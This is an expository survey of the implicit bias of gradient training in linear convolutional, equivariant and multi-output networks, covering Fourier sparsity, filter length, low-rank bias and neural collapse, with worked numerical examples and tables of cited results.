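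An orthogonally decomposable network behaves like a diagonal network that receives Sx instead of x. In their Theorem 2, β converges to the direction of Sᵀρ, where ρ is a stationary point of

minimise the ℓ_{2/L} penalty of ρ subject to y_n⟨Sx_n, ρ⟩ ≥ 1 for every n,

with the inner product taken without complex conjugation. With two layers ρ is a global optimum. The theorem also suggests a way to design architectures: someone who wants a predictor that is sparse after a particular orthogonal transformation can build a network with that transformation as S.

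### Starting conditions that guarantee zero loss

For a convolutional network, the condition on the start is that at every frequency d and for every layer l before the last,

|ŵ_{l,d}(0)|² − |ŵ_{L,d}(0)|² ≥ λ for some λ > 0.

Gradient flow changes |ŵ_{l,d}|² at the same rate in every layer, so the differences between layers stay constant, as in the conservation law for fully connected networks. Every coefficient in the earlier layers therefore keeps a magnitude of at least √λ. These layers pass every frequency on to the last layer, which keeps receiving a gradient as long as the loss is positive. Yun and colleagues deduce that the loss decreases at a rate of at least a constant times its square, so it tends to zero at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t. The constant contains the factor λ^(L−1), so the guaranteed rate can be very slow in a deep network.

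Setting the last layer to zero and drawing the other filters at random satisfies the condition with probability one, and Yun and colleagues note that the small layer need not be the last. But ordinary random initialisation almost never satisfies it. If both layers of a two-layer network with 100 inputs start with independent Gaussian weights of equal variance, the condition requires the same layer to have the smaller coefficient at all 51 distinct frequencies, which has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so violating it does not imply that training fails.

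Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem on homogeneous networks shows that the weights converge in direction once the loss tends to zero. Yun and colleagues also avoid the assumption about phases. Because the first layer's coefficients stay away from zero, Yun and colleagues can compare the relative growth rates of the frequencies directly, without needing |β̂_d| to go to infinity at inactive frequencies. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) addresses whether training converges at all, extending an earlier theory for fully connected networks with a squared loss to linear convolutional networks.

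### The remaining assumption, and a correction

Theorem 2 of Yun and colleagues still assumes that the gradient with respect to β converges in direction. In the ICLR 2021 version, they wrongly claimed that the theorem did not need this assumption, arguing that the gradient converges in direction whenever the weights do. They later found that this argument was not fully correct. The corrected version restores the assumption and leaves its removal for future work.

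At frequency d, the negative gradient for one layer's weights is r̂_d times the conjugated coefficients of the other layers. If those coefficients are negligible, the weights can converge in direction regardless of how r̂_d behaves. A fully connected network doesn't have this problem, because every row of its first layer moves along the whole vector r.

For gradient flow, a counting argument suggests that the assumption is redundant for almost all data sets. Convergence of the weights fixes r̂, up to scale, at the active frequencies. Suppose that predictors using only these frequencies form a k-dimensional space. For almost all data sets, at most k points can share the smallest margin of such a predictor, and the components of those points within the space are linearly independent. The active frequencies then determine the relative coefficients of all support vectors in r. The other points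 contribute negligibly to r, so its direction converges at the inactive frequencies too. With a single training point, the assumption holds automatically because r is always a multiple of that point.

### Experiments and the effect of the start

Yun and colleagues trained two-layer fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks on a regression task with input (1, 2) and target 1. They started all three architectures at the same predictors, in four random directions and at three scales. The networks followed different paths and stopped where the theory predicted. The end point depended less on the initial direction when the initial scale was small. As the scale goes to zero, the theoretical limits are (0.2, 0.4) for the fully connected network, (0, 0.5) for the diagonal network and (0.33, 0.33) for the convolutional network.

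For classification, Yun and colleagues added the input (0, −3) with label −1, which leaves the three max-margin directions unchanged. After two million steps, every network had a loss of about 10⁻⁵ or less, but the direction of β still depended considerably on the initialization. They attribute this to stopping before the loss reached zero.

A calculation with (1, 2) as the only data point shows how large the effect can be. If the layers of a two-layer convolutional network start with equal magnitudes at each frequency and produce β = (0, 1), the sum coefficient grows as the cube of the difference coefficient. At a loss of 10⁻⁵, the predictor is still 15° from (1, 1) and only about 3° from the ℓ2 direction (1, 2). It doesn't come within 3° of (1, 1) until the loss falls to about 10⁻⁵⁵. If the predictor instead starts at (0, 0.0001), it is within 0.1° of (1, 1) at a loss of 10⁻⁵.

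In regression, the start can also determine which frequencies are cheap. Yun and colleagues analyse convolutional networks whose data and initial filters are symmetric around position 0, so that all Fourier coefficients are real. The last layer starts at zero and the others share one filter w̄, multiplied by a scale α. For this start they prove convergence to a solution without any convergence assumptions. As α tends to zero, the solution minimises

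Σ_d |β̂_d| / |ŵ̄_d|^(L−2),

where ŵ̄_d is the Fourier coefficient of w̄. With three layers, doubling the initial filter's coefficient at a frequency halves the cost of using that frequency. With two layers the initial filter drops out. For very large α, the solution minimises a weighted sum of squares instead.

### What frequency sparsity could mean for images

Gunasekar and colleagues state that their results extend directly to two-dimensional convolutions, and they expect similar behaviour with zero padding instead of circular boundaries. For networks with several parallel filters, pooling and nonlinear activations, they expect a bias related to sparsity in frequency, though not exactly the same one, but they offer no proof or experiment to support this. Practical networks also use filters much shorter than the input, which changes the induced penalty.

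A predictor with few active frequencies responds to waves that extend across the whole image. A detector for an edge or a spot at one location needs many frequencies, so the penalty discourages it. This differs from the usual account of convolutional networks as detectors of local features, and is one reason to be cautious about applying the theorem to image classifiers.

Sparsity in frequency is also different from a preference for low frequencies. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews evidence that deep convolutional networks fit the low spatial frequencies of images first. The penalty R treats all frequencies alike, and which ones remain active depends on the data. In the worked example, the sum remains active because it is larger than the difference. Changing the training point to (1, −2) makes the difference larger in magnitude,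 and the two-layer network then approaches (1, −1)/√2, the highest frequency available. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the two preferences may often coincide.

Theorem 2 has a consequence for adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that alter its predicted class. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) uses the theorem to show that two-layer linear convolutional networks are maximally robust, among linear classifiers, to perturbations that change each Fourier coefficient by at most ε. Such a perturbation changes the output by at most ε Σ_d |β̂_d|, so minimising that sum at a fixed margin maximises the ε that the classifier withstands.

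For the training point (1, 2), the convolutional direction (1, 1) withstands changes of up to 2.12 in each Fourier coefficient, while the ℓ2 direction (1, 2) withstands only 1.77. The ℓ2 direction is more robust to perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, withstanding lengths up to 2.24, compared with 2.12 for the convolutional direction. On images, the worst Fourier perturbations concentrate around subtle details of the object. The robustness guarantee depends on the assumptions of Theorem 2 and describes the limit of training, so it does not establish the same robustness for a network whose training stops at an ordinary loss.

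## Short filters, several channels and other symmetries

When a convolutional network's filters are as long as the input, one can set each Fourier coefficient independently, and so minimise the weight norm needed at each frequency separately. Practical networks use much shorter filters, often 3 × 3 pixels. The Fourier coefficients of a filter with K weights lie in a K-dimensional subspace, so changing the coefficient at one frequency also changes others. The network is still homogeneous, so gradient flow still converges in direction to a KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem once the loss is low enough. But the penalty on β no longer has a simple formula.

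*Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) studies this penalty for two-layer networks with one convolution and a fully connected output layer. These networks can produce every linear predictor even with filters of length K = 1, so the filter length affects only how large the weights must be for a given predictor.

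### How filter length changes the penalty

Let u be the filter and v the output layer, so that β̂_d = û_d v̂_d. Once u is fixed, v̂_d has to equal β̂_d/û_d. Giving the two layers equal norms then minimises the sum of squares, and

R(β) = 2 min √(Σ_d |β̂_d|²/|û_d|²),

where the minimum is over filters u of length 1. For full-width filters this equals 2 Σ_d |β̂_d|. A filter with one weight has the same |û_d| at every frequency, which gives R(β) = 2√D ‖β‖, so the penalty depends only on the Euclidean norm. For two weights, Jagadeesan and colleagues derive

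R(β) = 2√D · √(inf Σ_d |β̂_d|²/(1 + α cos(2πd/D))),

with the infimum over α between −1 and 1. They consider a closed form unlikely even in this case. Since the cosine varies gradually, nearby frequencies have similar costs.

The table applies these formulas to three predictors of length 1 for D = 4.

| Predictor | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
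| (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Longer filters reduce the weight norm needed to concentrate β on a few frequencies, while the spike needs the same norm at every filter length. With two weights per filter, the network is biased toward the lowest and highest frequencies but not the one in between.

For filters with K weights, R(β) is at most its value for K = 1 and at least 1/√K times that value. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so its penalty is within a factor of 3 of a multiple of the Euclidean norm, however large the image is.

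### Why extra output channels do not lower the cost

Practical convolutional layers apply many filters in parallel, each producing one output channel. With C channels, the network has C filters and C vectors of output weights, and β is the sum of the channels' contributions. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that adding output channels does not lower R(β) if the input has a single channel, as a greyscale image does.

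Their proof first rewrites the minimisation in terms of a matrix Z. Stacking the filters and output weights gives a matrix with K + D rows and one column per channel, and Z is this matrix times its transpose. The sum of squared weights is the trace of Z, and β depends linearly on the entries of Z. Computing R(β) therefore means minimising the trace of Z under linear constraints, where Z must be positive semidefinite and have rank at most C. Only the rank condition is non-convex. Without it, the problem is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve efficiently.

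Dropping a condition can only lower the minimum. To show that it stays the same, the proof merges all channels into one. At an optimum of the semidefinite programme, each channel c satisfies

v̂_{c,d} = λ_d · (complex conjugate of û_{c,d}),

with the same λ_d for every channel. Hence β̂_d = λ_d Σ_c |û_{c,d}|². A single filter u with |û_d|² = Σ_c |û_{c,d}|² would produce the same β from weights with the same sum of squares.

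The difficulty is finding such a filter with only K weights. For example, the filters (1, 0) and (1, 1) merge into approximately (1.62, 0.62). The squares of the merged filter's entries sum to 3 and the product of its entries is 1, which match the totals over the two original filters. For general K, the proof constructs the filter from the roots of a polynomial.

It also follows that R is a norm for every K and C. Minimising R(β) under the margin constraints is therefore a convex problem, although the corresponding problem over the weights is not.

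### Colour images

A colour image has three input channels. In general, if there are M input channels, the predictor is a matrix B with D rows and one column per channel. With K = 1, each output channel applies the same spatial pattern to every colour, up to scaling, and so contributes a matrix of rank one. To produce every possible B, a network needs K·C to be at least the smaller of M and D. The penalty can therefore depend on C. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it stops doing so once C ≥ MK, and conjecture that C ≥ M is enough. They prove the conjecture for the shortest and longest filters, where the penalty has a closed form:

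- For K = 1, R(B) is 2√D times the nuclear norm of B, the sum of its singular values. This holds when C is at least the smaller of M and D.
- For K = D, R(B) = 2 Σ_d √(Σ_m |B̂_{d,m}|²) for every C, where B̂_{d,m} is the Fourier coefficient of column m at frequency d.

The nuclear norm favours low-rank matrices, in which the colours share a few spatial patterns. The full-width penalty favours few active frequencies, shared across the colours. Suppose D = 4 and there are two colours, each with a spike of size 1 in its column of B. If the spikes are at the same position, R is 5.66 for both K = 1 and K = 4. If one spike moves to the next position, R rises to 8 for K = 1 but stays at 5.66 for K = 4, because the shift changes only the phases of the coefficients.

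### From the smallest weights to trained weights

These formulas concern the smallest weights that can produce a predictor, so they describe a trained predictor only if training reaches a global optimum of the parameter-space problem, not just a KKT point. Jagadeesan and colleagues do not prove that it does, but they test one consequence, which is that when C ≥ M, the penalty of the trained predictor should not depend on C once the predictor is scaled to margin 1.

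They trained two-layer linear networks to distinguish 0 from 1 on 128 MNIST images, stopping at an exponential loss of 10⁻⁶. They then rescaled the weights to margin 1 and recorded the sum of their squares, which is an upper bound on R. With one-weight filters, this sum was 10.28 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 output channels. With 3 × 3 filters, it was 4.50 for both 4 and 8 channels. With full-width 28 × 28 filters, it was 2.77 and 2.72, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

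The next table gives the sums for a task with three input channels, distinguishing cars from dogs in CIFAR-10.

| Output channels | 1 × 1 filter | 3 × 3 filter | 8 × 8 filter | 20 × 20 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246.0 | 215.2 | 202.3 | 131.2 |
| 2 | 246.3 | 182.8 | 168.4 | 124.7 |
| 3 | 246.0 | 182.8 | 165.3 | 123.6 |
| 8 | 245.6 | 182.8 | 164.9 | 123.6 |

As predicted, the sum changes little beyond three channels. With 1 × 1 filters, one channel is enough, as would happen if the best predictor has rank one and so uses the same spatial pattern for every colour. Zero padding gave similar results to circular boundaries, although the theory does not cover zero padding.

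These experiments did not reach the limit of training. For full-width filters on CIFAR-10, the trained predictor had a penalty of 114.85, compared with a minimum possible value of 82.85. Jagadeesan and colleagues attribute the gap to slow convergence. The results therefore support independence from C at a practical loss, but not the claim that training minimises R.

The median over five runs showed the same pattern for ReLU networks on MNIST. But in one set of runs, four had a sum of about 11.4 and the fifth had 109.5. Jagadeesan and colleagues say this is probably because the fifth run approached a stationary point that was not a local minimum.

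Another experiment placed each digit in the corner of a blank image four times as wide and high. A single layer that starts at zero would never give weight to pixels that are always blank, but the convolutional networks did. With large filters, their predictors repeated a pattern across the whole image. A predictor that is sparse in frequency looks like this in pixel space because a few waves add up to a pattern that extends everywhere.

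### One training example

For two layers and a single training example, Yun and colleagues prove without any convergence assumptions where gradient flow goes. The output is again v₁ᵀM(x)v₂, but their data matrix M(x) has only K rows, one for each filter weight.

With only one training example, the same matrix M(x) appears in every gradient, so its singular vectors can replace the Fourier waves. Each pair of singular vectors behaves like one coordinate of a two-layer diagonal network whose input is the corresponding singular value, and the coordinate with the largest singular value eventually dominates. With several examples, the matrices generally have different singular vectors, so the problem no longer separates into coordinates.

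Theorem 3 of Yun and colleagues requires the same condition on the initial weights as their theorem for full-width filters, except that pairs of singular vectors replace frequencies. Under this condition, the loss tends to zero and the two layers converge in direction to the leading singular vectors.

For an example with label +1, the limit directions for the two shortest filters are:

- K = 1: the direction of x itself, which is the ℓ2 max-margin direction.
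- K = 2: the direction of 2x + x⁺ + x⁻ if ⟨x, x⁺⟩ > 0, and of 2x − x⁺ − x⁻ if ⟨x, x⁺⟩ < 0, where x⁺ and x⁻ are x shifted by one position in either direction.

The sum smooths x by suppressing high frequencies, while the difference suppresses low frequencies. Which one applies depends on whether neighbouring entries of x tend to have the same sign.

For x = (3, 1, 0, 0), the inner product ⟨x, x⁺⟩ is 3, so the two-weight filter smooths. The table also gives the limits for longer filters, calculated from the leading singular vectors.

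| Filter length | Limit direction | Normalised ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.95, 0.32, 0, 0) | 3.16 |
| 2 | (0.76, 0.55, 0.11, 0.33) | 2.84 |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.53, 0.37, 0.44) | 2.40 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.00 |

As the filter lengthens, the predictor spreads over more of the input and its Euclidean margin falls.

In regression, the limit depends on the initial weights, and the leading singular vectors dominate only if those weights are very small. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2026) shows a related effect for the squared loss in networks made entirely of convolutions. The differences between the squared norms of successive filters stay constant during training. For two-dimensional inputs, these constants and the current end-to-end filter together determine how that filter changes, except at certain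 degenerate filters. The constants become negligible in classification, where the weights go to infinity, but they can still matter in regression.

### A symmetric start that traps the network

The condition on the start in Theorem 3 excludes cases in which the leading singular vectors never become active. Vardi and colleagues construct one for a convolutional network that reads its input in two separate patches. The network has a filter w with two weights, applied to both patches, and an output weight for each patch:

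f(x) = v₁⟨w, x⁽¹⁾⟩ + v₂⟨w, x⁽²⟩⟩.

The only training example has label +1 and the patches x⁽¹⁾ = (4, 1/√2) and x⁽²⁾ = (−4, 1/√2). Training starts at w = (0, 1) and v = (1/√2, 1/√2). Both patches then have the same inner product with w, so the two output weights have equal gradients and remain equal. The gradient with respect to w is proportional to v₁x⁽¹⁾ + v₂x⁽²⁾. Since v₁ = v₂, the entries 4 and −4 cancel, and the first weight of the filter stays at zero.

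The network can therefore use only the small entries of the patches. The loss tends to zero, and the weights converge to their initial direction. At margin 1, the squared weights sum to 2.

This KKT point is not a local optimum. Changing the filter to (0.1, 0.99) and the output weights to about (0.757, 0.657) raises the margin to 1.03 and lowers the sum of squares to 1.995. Tilting the filter towards the first patch helps only if that patch also gets a larger output weight, so both layers must change at once. The global optimum has w proportional to (1, 0) and v proportional to (1, −1), with a sum of squares of 0.35.

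Every hidden unit in this example has nonzero weights and a nonzero input, yet the limit is not even locally optimal. So Vardi and colleagues' guarantee for two-layer linear networks without zero units does not extend to shared weights. The example also holds with ReLU activations, because both inner products are positive.

In the linear network, however, the leading component stays inactive only if w₁ + (v₁ − v₂)/√2 is exactly zero at the start. Otherwise this sum grows faster than the corresponding sum for the other component, and gradient flow approaches the global optimum. A small random perturbation of the initial weights is therefore enough to escape the trap, although this may be slow.

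### Rotations, reflections and other groups

An ordinary convolution treats all shifts of its input alike. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) replaces the shifts with other groups of symmetries, such as the eight rotations and reflections of a square. The input assigns one number to each element of the group. Each hidden layer has a full-width filter, with one weight per group element, and the output layer is fully connected.

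If the order of the symmetries does not matter, as with shifts in several dimensions, the Fourier coefficients are still single numbers and the penalty is still the ℓp penalty with p = 2/L. Lawrence and colleagues show this by applying the theorem of Yun and colleagues on orthogonally decomposable networks. They omit the assumption that the gradient converges in direction. Yun and colleagues later restored this assumption to their theorem, so the result of Lawrence and colleagues needs it too.

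Order does matter for a square: rotating and then reflecting it generally differs from reflecting and then rotating it. For such groups, some Fourier coefficients are matrices, and a convolution multiplies them as matrices. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, for more than two layers, the limit direction is that of a stationary point of

minimise Σ_ρ d_ρ Σ_i σ_{ρ,i}^(2/L) subject to y_n⟨β, x_n⟩ ≥ 1 for every n.

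Here ρ indexes the coefficient matrices of β, d_ρ is the number of rows in matrix ρ, and σ_{ρ,i} are its singular values. The theorem makes the same convergence assumptions as Gunasekar and colleagues. The penalty favours predictors with few nonzero coefficients and low-rank coefficient matrices.

For the square, the eight numbers in β become four single coefficients and one 2 × 2 matrix. In a three-layer network, this matrix contributes 2 to the penalty if its singular values are 1 and 0, and 3.17 if it has the same Frobenius norm but two equal singular values.

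A predictor with a small penalty tends to have many nonzero entries in the original space. By an uncertainty theorem of Meshulam, β has at least |G| / Σ_ρ d_ρ rank(β̂(ρ)) nonzero entries, where |G| is the size of the group. For a group of eight elements, if the only nonzero Fourier coefficient of β is a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, the sum is 2, so at least four of the eight entries of β are nonzero.

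Lawrence and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks and found that group-convolutional ones reached a smaller group Fourier penalty than ordinary convolutional or fully connected ones. This held both on random data for the symmetries of the square and on MNIST images of 1 and 5. On the random data, the penalty approached its estimated minimum. Linear approximations of ReLU networks around each training example showed a similar tendency. All measurements used only training data, and they note that the preference for a small penalty could help or hurt generalisation, depending on whether the true predictor has a small Fourier penalty.

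## Several outputs: depth favours low rank

The equivariant networks of Lawrence and colleagues have a penalty on singular values because some of their Fourier coefficients are matrices. Fully connected networks have such a penalty too, as soon as they have more than one output. With K outputs, the layers multiply out to a matrix B with one row per output, and R(B) is again the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce it. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, prove that

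R(B) = L Σ_i σ_i^(2/L),

where the σ_i are the singular values of B. Every hidden layer must have at least as many units as there are inputs or outputs, whichever number is smaller.

For one layer, R(B) is the squared Frobenius norm. For two layers, it is twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. For three or more layers, the exponent is below 1, and R(B) is a power of a Schatten quasi-norm. This penalty favours matrices with few nonzero singular values, just as the penalty of a deep diagonal network favours vectors with few nonzero entries. As L grows, R(B)/L approaches the rank of B.

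A matrix with a single row β has only one singular value, ‖β‖, so the formula reduces to the penalty L‖β‖^(2/L) for one output. Every nonzero row has rank one, so a preference for low rank does not favour one over another. Depth changes the preferred solution only when B can have different ranks.

The construction that attains R(B) gives each layer the singular values σ_i^(1/L) and aligns the singular vectors of neighbouring layers. One way to prove the lower bound uses a theorem from *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms* (Shang, Liu and Cheng, 2016). Let ‖B‖_(p) = (Σσ_i^p)^(1/p), so that p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm. If 1/p = 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, then ‖B‖_(p) is the smallest possible product of ‖U‖_(p₁) and ‖V‖_(p₂) over all factorisations B = UV. Splitting off layers with p₁ = 2 adds ½ to 1/p for each layer, so L layers give p = 2/L. The inequality between arithmetic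 and geometric means then bounds the product of norms by a sum of squares, as it did for one output.

Other architectures lead to other penalties on B. For diagonal layers followed by a fully connected output layer, Dai and colleagues obtain L Σ_i ‖b_i‖^(2/L), where b_i is the column of B for input i. This penalty favours matrices in which all outputs depend on the same few inputs.

### The multiclass margin

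A classifier with K classes computes the scores Bx and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of a training example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the margin of B is the smallest of these over the training set. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

Σ_n log(1 + Σ_{c≠y_n} exp(−g_{n,c})),

where g_{n,c} is the gap between the score of the correct class y_n and that of class c. For two classes this is the logistic loss applied to the difference between the two rows of B. Adding the same vector to every row changes no gap.

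The max-margin problem for the weights is now to minimise ‖w‖² subject to every gap being at least 1. This is again equivalent to minimising R(B) under the same constraints. Lyu and Li's theorem on KKT points also applies here once the total loss is below log 2.

The conservation law still holds, so the layers become balanced as their norms go to infinity. They need not approach rank one, because the last layer now has more than one row. Balanced layers share the same nonzero singular values and have matching singular vectors, so in the limit gradient flow produces its matrix B using weights with the smallest possible sum of squares. With three or more layers, however, B does not always minimize that sum among matrices with margin 1.

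### Four classes

Suppose there are four classes with one training example each, and the inputs are one-hot vectors, so example c has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. The scores of example c are then column c of B, and the constraints require each diagonal entry to exceed every other entry in its column by at least 1.

One solution, I − J/4, treats all classes alike, where J is the matrix of ones. It has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so every gap equals 1. Its singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

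Another solution places the classes at the corners of a square with coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and uses inner products between corners as scores. This gives the circulant matrix with rows

- (1, 0, −1, 0)
- (0, 1, 0, −1)
- (−1, 0, 1, 0)
- (0, −1, 0, 1).

The gap is 1 between neighbouring corners and 2 between opposite ones. The singular values are 2, 2, 0 and 0.

Both matrices have margin 1. The table compares R(B)/L, the average squared norm per layer, which is 3 for the symmetric solution and 2 · 2^(2/L) for the square.

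| Layers | Symmetric, rank 3 | Square, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.30 |

With four or more layers, the square achieves the same margin as the symmetric solution with a smaller weight norm. This requires at least four classes, because three classes need rank two and their symmetric solution already has rank two.

With one or two layers, no matrix with margin 1 has a smaller R than the symmetric solution. Relabelling the classes does not change R, and R is convex, so averaging a solution over all relabellings cannot increase R. The average has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, and the matrix of this form with margin 1 and the smallest R is I − J/4.

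The argument fails at three layers, where R is no longer convex. There are three ways to choose which classes are at opposite corners of the square, and the average of the three resulting matrices is 4/3 times the symmetric solution. With four layers, each of the three matrices has R = 11.3, but their average has R = 13.9. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove that the same holds for ReLU networks with three or more layers, at least two inputs and at least two outputs: two functions can each need a sum of squared weights of only 1 while their average needs a larger sum. The smallest sum of squared weights is therefore not a power of any norm on functions.

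The square gains its advantage from repeated multiplication, which shrinks its singular values less. Suppose that each of four layers has Frobenius norm 1. In the symmetric solution, each layer has three singular values of 1/√3, and the product has three singular values of 1/9 and a margin of 1/9. In the square, each layer has two singular values of 1/√2, and the product has two singular values of 1/4 and a margin of 1/8. If B itself has Frobenius norm 1, as it would with a single layer, the symmetric solution has the larger margin, 0.58 compared with 0.35 for the square.

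### Neural collapse in a deep linear model

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern in classifiers trained well beyond the point where they fit all their training data. The features entering the last layer become nearly identical within each class. The centred class means form a regular simplex, and the last layer's weights align with it.

The symmetric solution has this geometry, with its four columns at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, ask whether depth preserves this arrangement. They assume that the early part of a network can place the features of each training example anywhere, so they treat these features as free variables followed by several linear layers. This is the same as a deep linear network with one-hot inputs whose first layer stores the features. The four-class example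 is the smallest interesting case. The layer counts below are one higher than those of Garrod and colleagues because they include the features as a layer.

They prove that, in networks at least K units wide, the collapsed solution is not a global optimum of the max-margin problem when there are three layers and at least six classes, or four or more layers and at least four classes. For an even number of classes, the proof compares the collapsed solution with an arrangement of K/2 opposite pairs, which for four classes is the square. Earlier work had attributed the failure of collapse in deep models to an explicit penalty on the weights, but this result involves no such penalty.

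The collapsed solution is still a local optimum. All its gaps equal 1, and to first order the penalty increases with the sum of the gaps. A small change that satisfies the constraints therefore raises the penalty unless it leaves every gap unchanged. In that case, the change adds the same vector to all rows of B, which also raises the penalty.

### The limit of large depth

For large L, R(B)/L is approximately

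rank(B) + (2/L) Σ log σ_i,

with the sum over the nonzero singular values. The rank matters first. Rank one is not enough for three or more classes, because the scores of every example are then multiples of one fixed vector, and only its largest or its smallest entry can win. Rank two is enough for any number of classes, since one can place them on a circle. The second term then favours a small product of the two singular values.

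Garrod and colleagues prove that in this limit the best arrangement is a regular polygon with K corners. They compare only positive semidefinite score matrices in which all examples of a class have the same scores and all features have equal length. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found the polygon in shallow models with two hidden units, as one of a family of max-margin arrangements called softmax codes. In a deep network, the polygon can be optimal even without a restriction on width.

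The next table gives R(B)/L for three arrangements of ten classes, each with margin 1.

| Layers | Simplex, rank 9 | Five opposite pairs, rank 5 | Regular decagon, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.8 |

As depth increases, the preferred rank among the three falls from nine to five to two. The decagon's margin relative to the Frobenius norm of B is about a twelfth of the simplex's, because its neighbouring classes are only 36° apart.

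In experiments with ten classes, Garrod and colleagues found that the effective rank of the trained score matrix fell steadily with depth. The effective rank equals r when the matrix has r equal nonzero singular values, and it gives less weight to small ones. In eleven-layer networks that reached rank two, the classes lay almost evenly around a circle. In five-layer networks, solutions of rank r had nearly the same normalised margin as a shallow network with r hidden units. The eleven-layer and five-layer experiments are weaker evidence about unpenalised training, because the first two thirds of each run included a small penalty on the weights to speed up convergence.

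### Which solution gradient flow reaches

A comparison of costs does not say where training ends. For a single layer, Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to cross-entropy with several classes, so gradient descent does minimise the Frobenius norm. For deeper networks, Garrod and colleagues follow gradient flow from special starting weights built from Hadamard matrices, which consist of entries ±1 and have orthogonal columns. The number of classes must be a power of two. The singular vectors then never change, and if the layers start balanced, each singular value a_i of B grows at the rate

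da_i/dt = a_i^(2−2/L) · (a factor set by the loss).

This is the equation of a diagonal network with singular values in place of entries. With four classes, there are three singular values, and each score gap is the average of two of them.

While all scores are small, the factor is almost the same for every singular value. With two layers the exponent is 1, so the slightly larger factor of the smaller singular values makes the singular values more equal. With more layers, larger singular values grow faster relative to their size. Suppose that in a four-layer network two singular values start at 0.01 and the third at 0.005. When the first two reach 0.25, the third is only about 0.027, so the ratio of the larger values to the third has risen from 2 to about 9.

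Garrod and colleagues prove that if two equal singular values are more than 2^(L/(L−2)) times the third, their ratio to the third grows forever and the network converges to the square. The diagonal network trained on the point (1, 2) has the same threshold. The third singular value corresponds to the stronger feature in that network, because it contributes to both of the smallest gaps, while each of the other two contributes to only one. With four layers the threshold is 4, so the run above converges to the square.

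With three layers, the symmetric solution has a smaller weight norm than the square, yet gradient flow still converges to the square from such starts. If the three singular values start exactly equal, however, they stay equal at every depth, and the network ends at the symmetric solution even where the square has the smaller norm. The singular values don't have to stay exactly equal throughout training for this to happen, because near the symmetric direction, small differences between them grow only until the score gap reaches 4(1 − 2/L), which is 2 for four layers, and then shrink.

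For general initial weights, then, the theory guarantees balanced layers and a KKT point, but not the matrix with the smallest R(B). Garrod and colleagues observed the same early separation of singular values when training started from small random weights, but did not prove it.

### Why collapse persists

If deep networks can fit the data with smaller weights than neural collapse requires, the frequency of collapse in practice needs an explanation. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, look for one in the shape of the loss. They study the same linear model with an explicit penalty on the squared weights. When this penalty is weak, some collapsed solutions are critical points where the loss has no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent cannot easily leave them.

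They also compare the dimensions of the sets of weights that produce each solution. A solution of rank r uses r perpendicular directions in each hidden layer, and specifying them in d dimensions takes roughly rd numbers. As the width d grows, the dimension of the set of collapsed solutions therefore approaches (K − 1)/r times that of a rank-r solution. For ten classes and rank five, the ratio is 1.8. In their experiments, collapse was rare in narrow networks and became more common as the width increased and as the penalty weakened.

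A set of larger dimension does not necessarily attract more starting points, and Garrod and Keating present the argument as a heuristic. They find that flatness does not provide an explanation, because as the penalty vanishes, the curvature tends to zero at the same rate at the collapsed solution and at the opposite-pairs solution.

The 2026 paper also gives a reason based on training. Garrod and colleagues prove that, for small Gaussian weights and very wide layers, B initially moves in the direction of I − J/K. The random layers barely distort the gradient, so all the relevant singular values start growing at nearly the same speed. Depth amplifies differences between singular values, but these differences start small, so the network can reach the region where collapse is stable before the singular values separate. The theorem covers only the very start of training, but the final effective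 rank did increase with width in four-layer networks with ten classes.

### Nonlinear networks and generalisation

*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of emerging low rank as almost entirely limited to deep linear networks. Garrod and Keating provide one exception. Under a technical assumption about the mean of the features, they prove that collapse is not globally optimal in the penalised model with ReLU layers either, for at least ten classes and six layers.

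Garrod and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 image classifiers with one to eight added ReLU layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without a weight penalty. With one added layer, the effective rank of the class scores was close to nine, as expected under collapse for ten classes. The rank fell as they added layers, more so on MNIST, and generally rose with width. Across 45 MNIST models, lower rank tended to go with worse test performance, though some high-rank models also generalised poorly. This is consistent with low-rank solutions having smaller margins, but the models also differed in depth and width, which could affect test performance in other ways.

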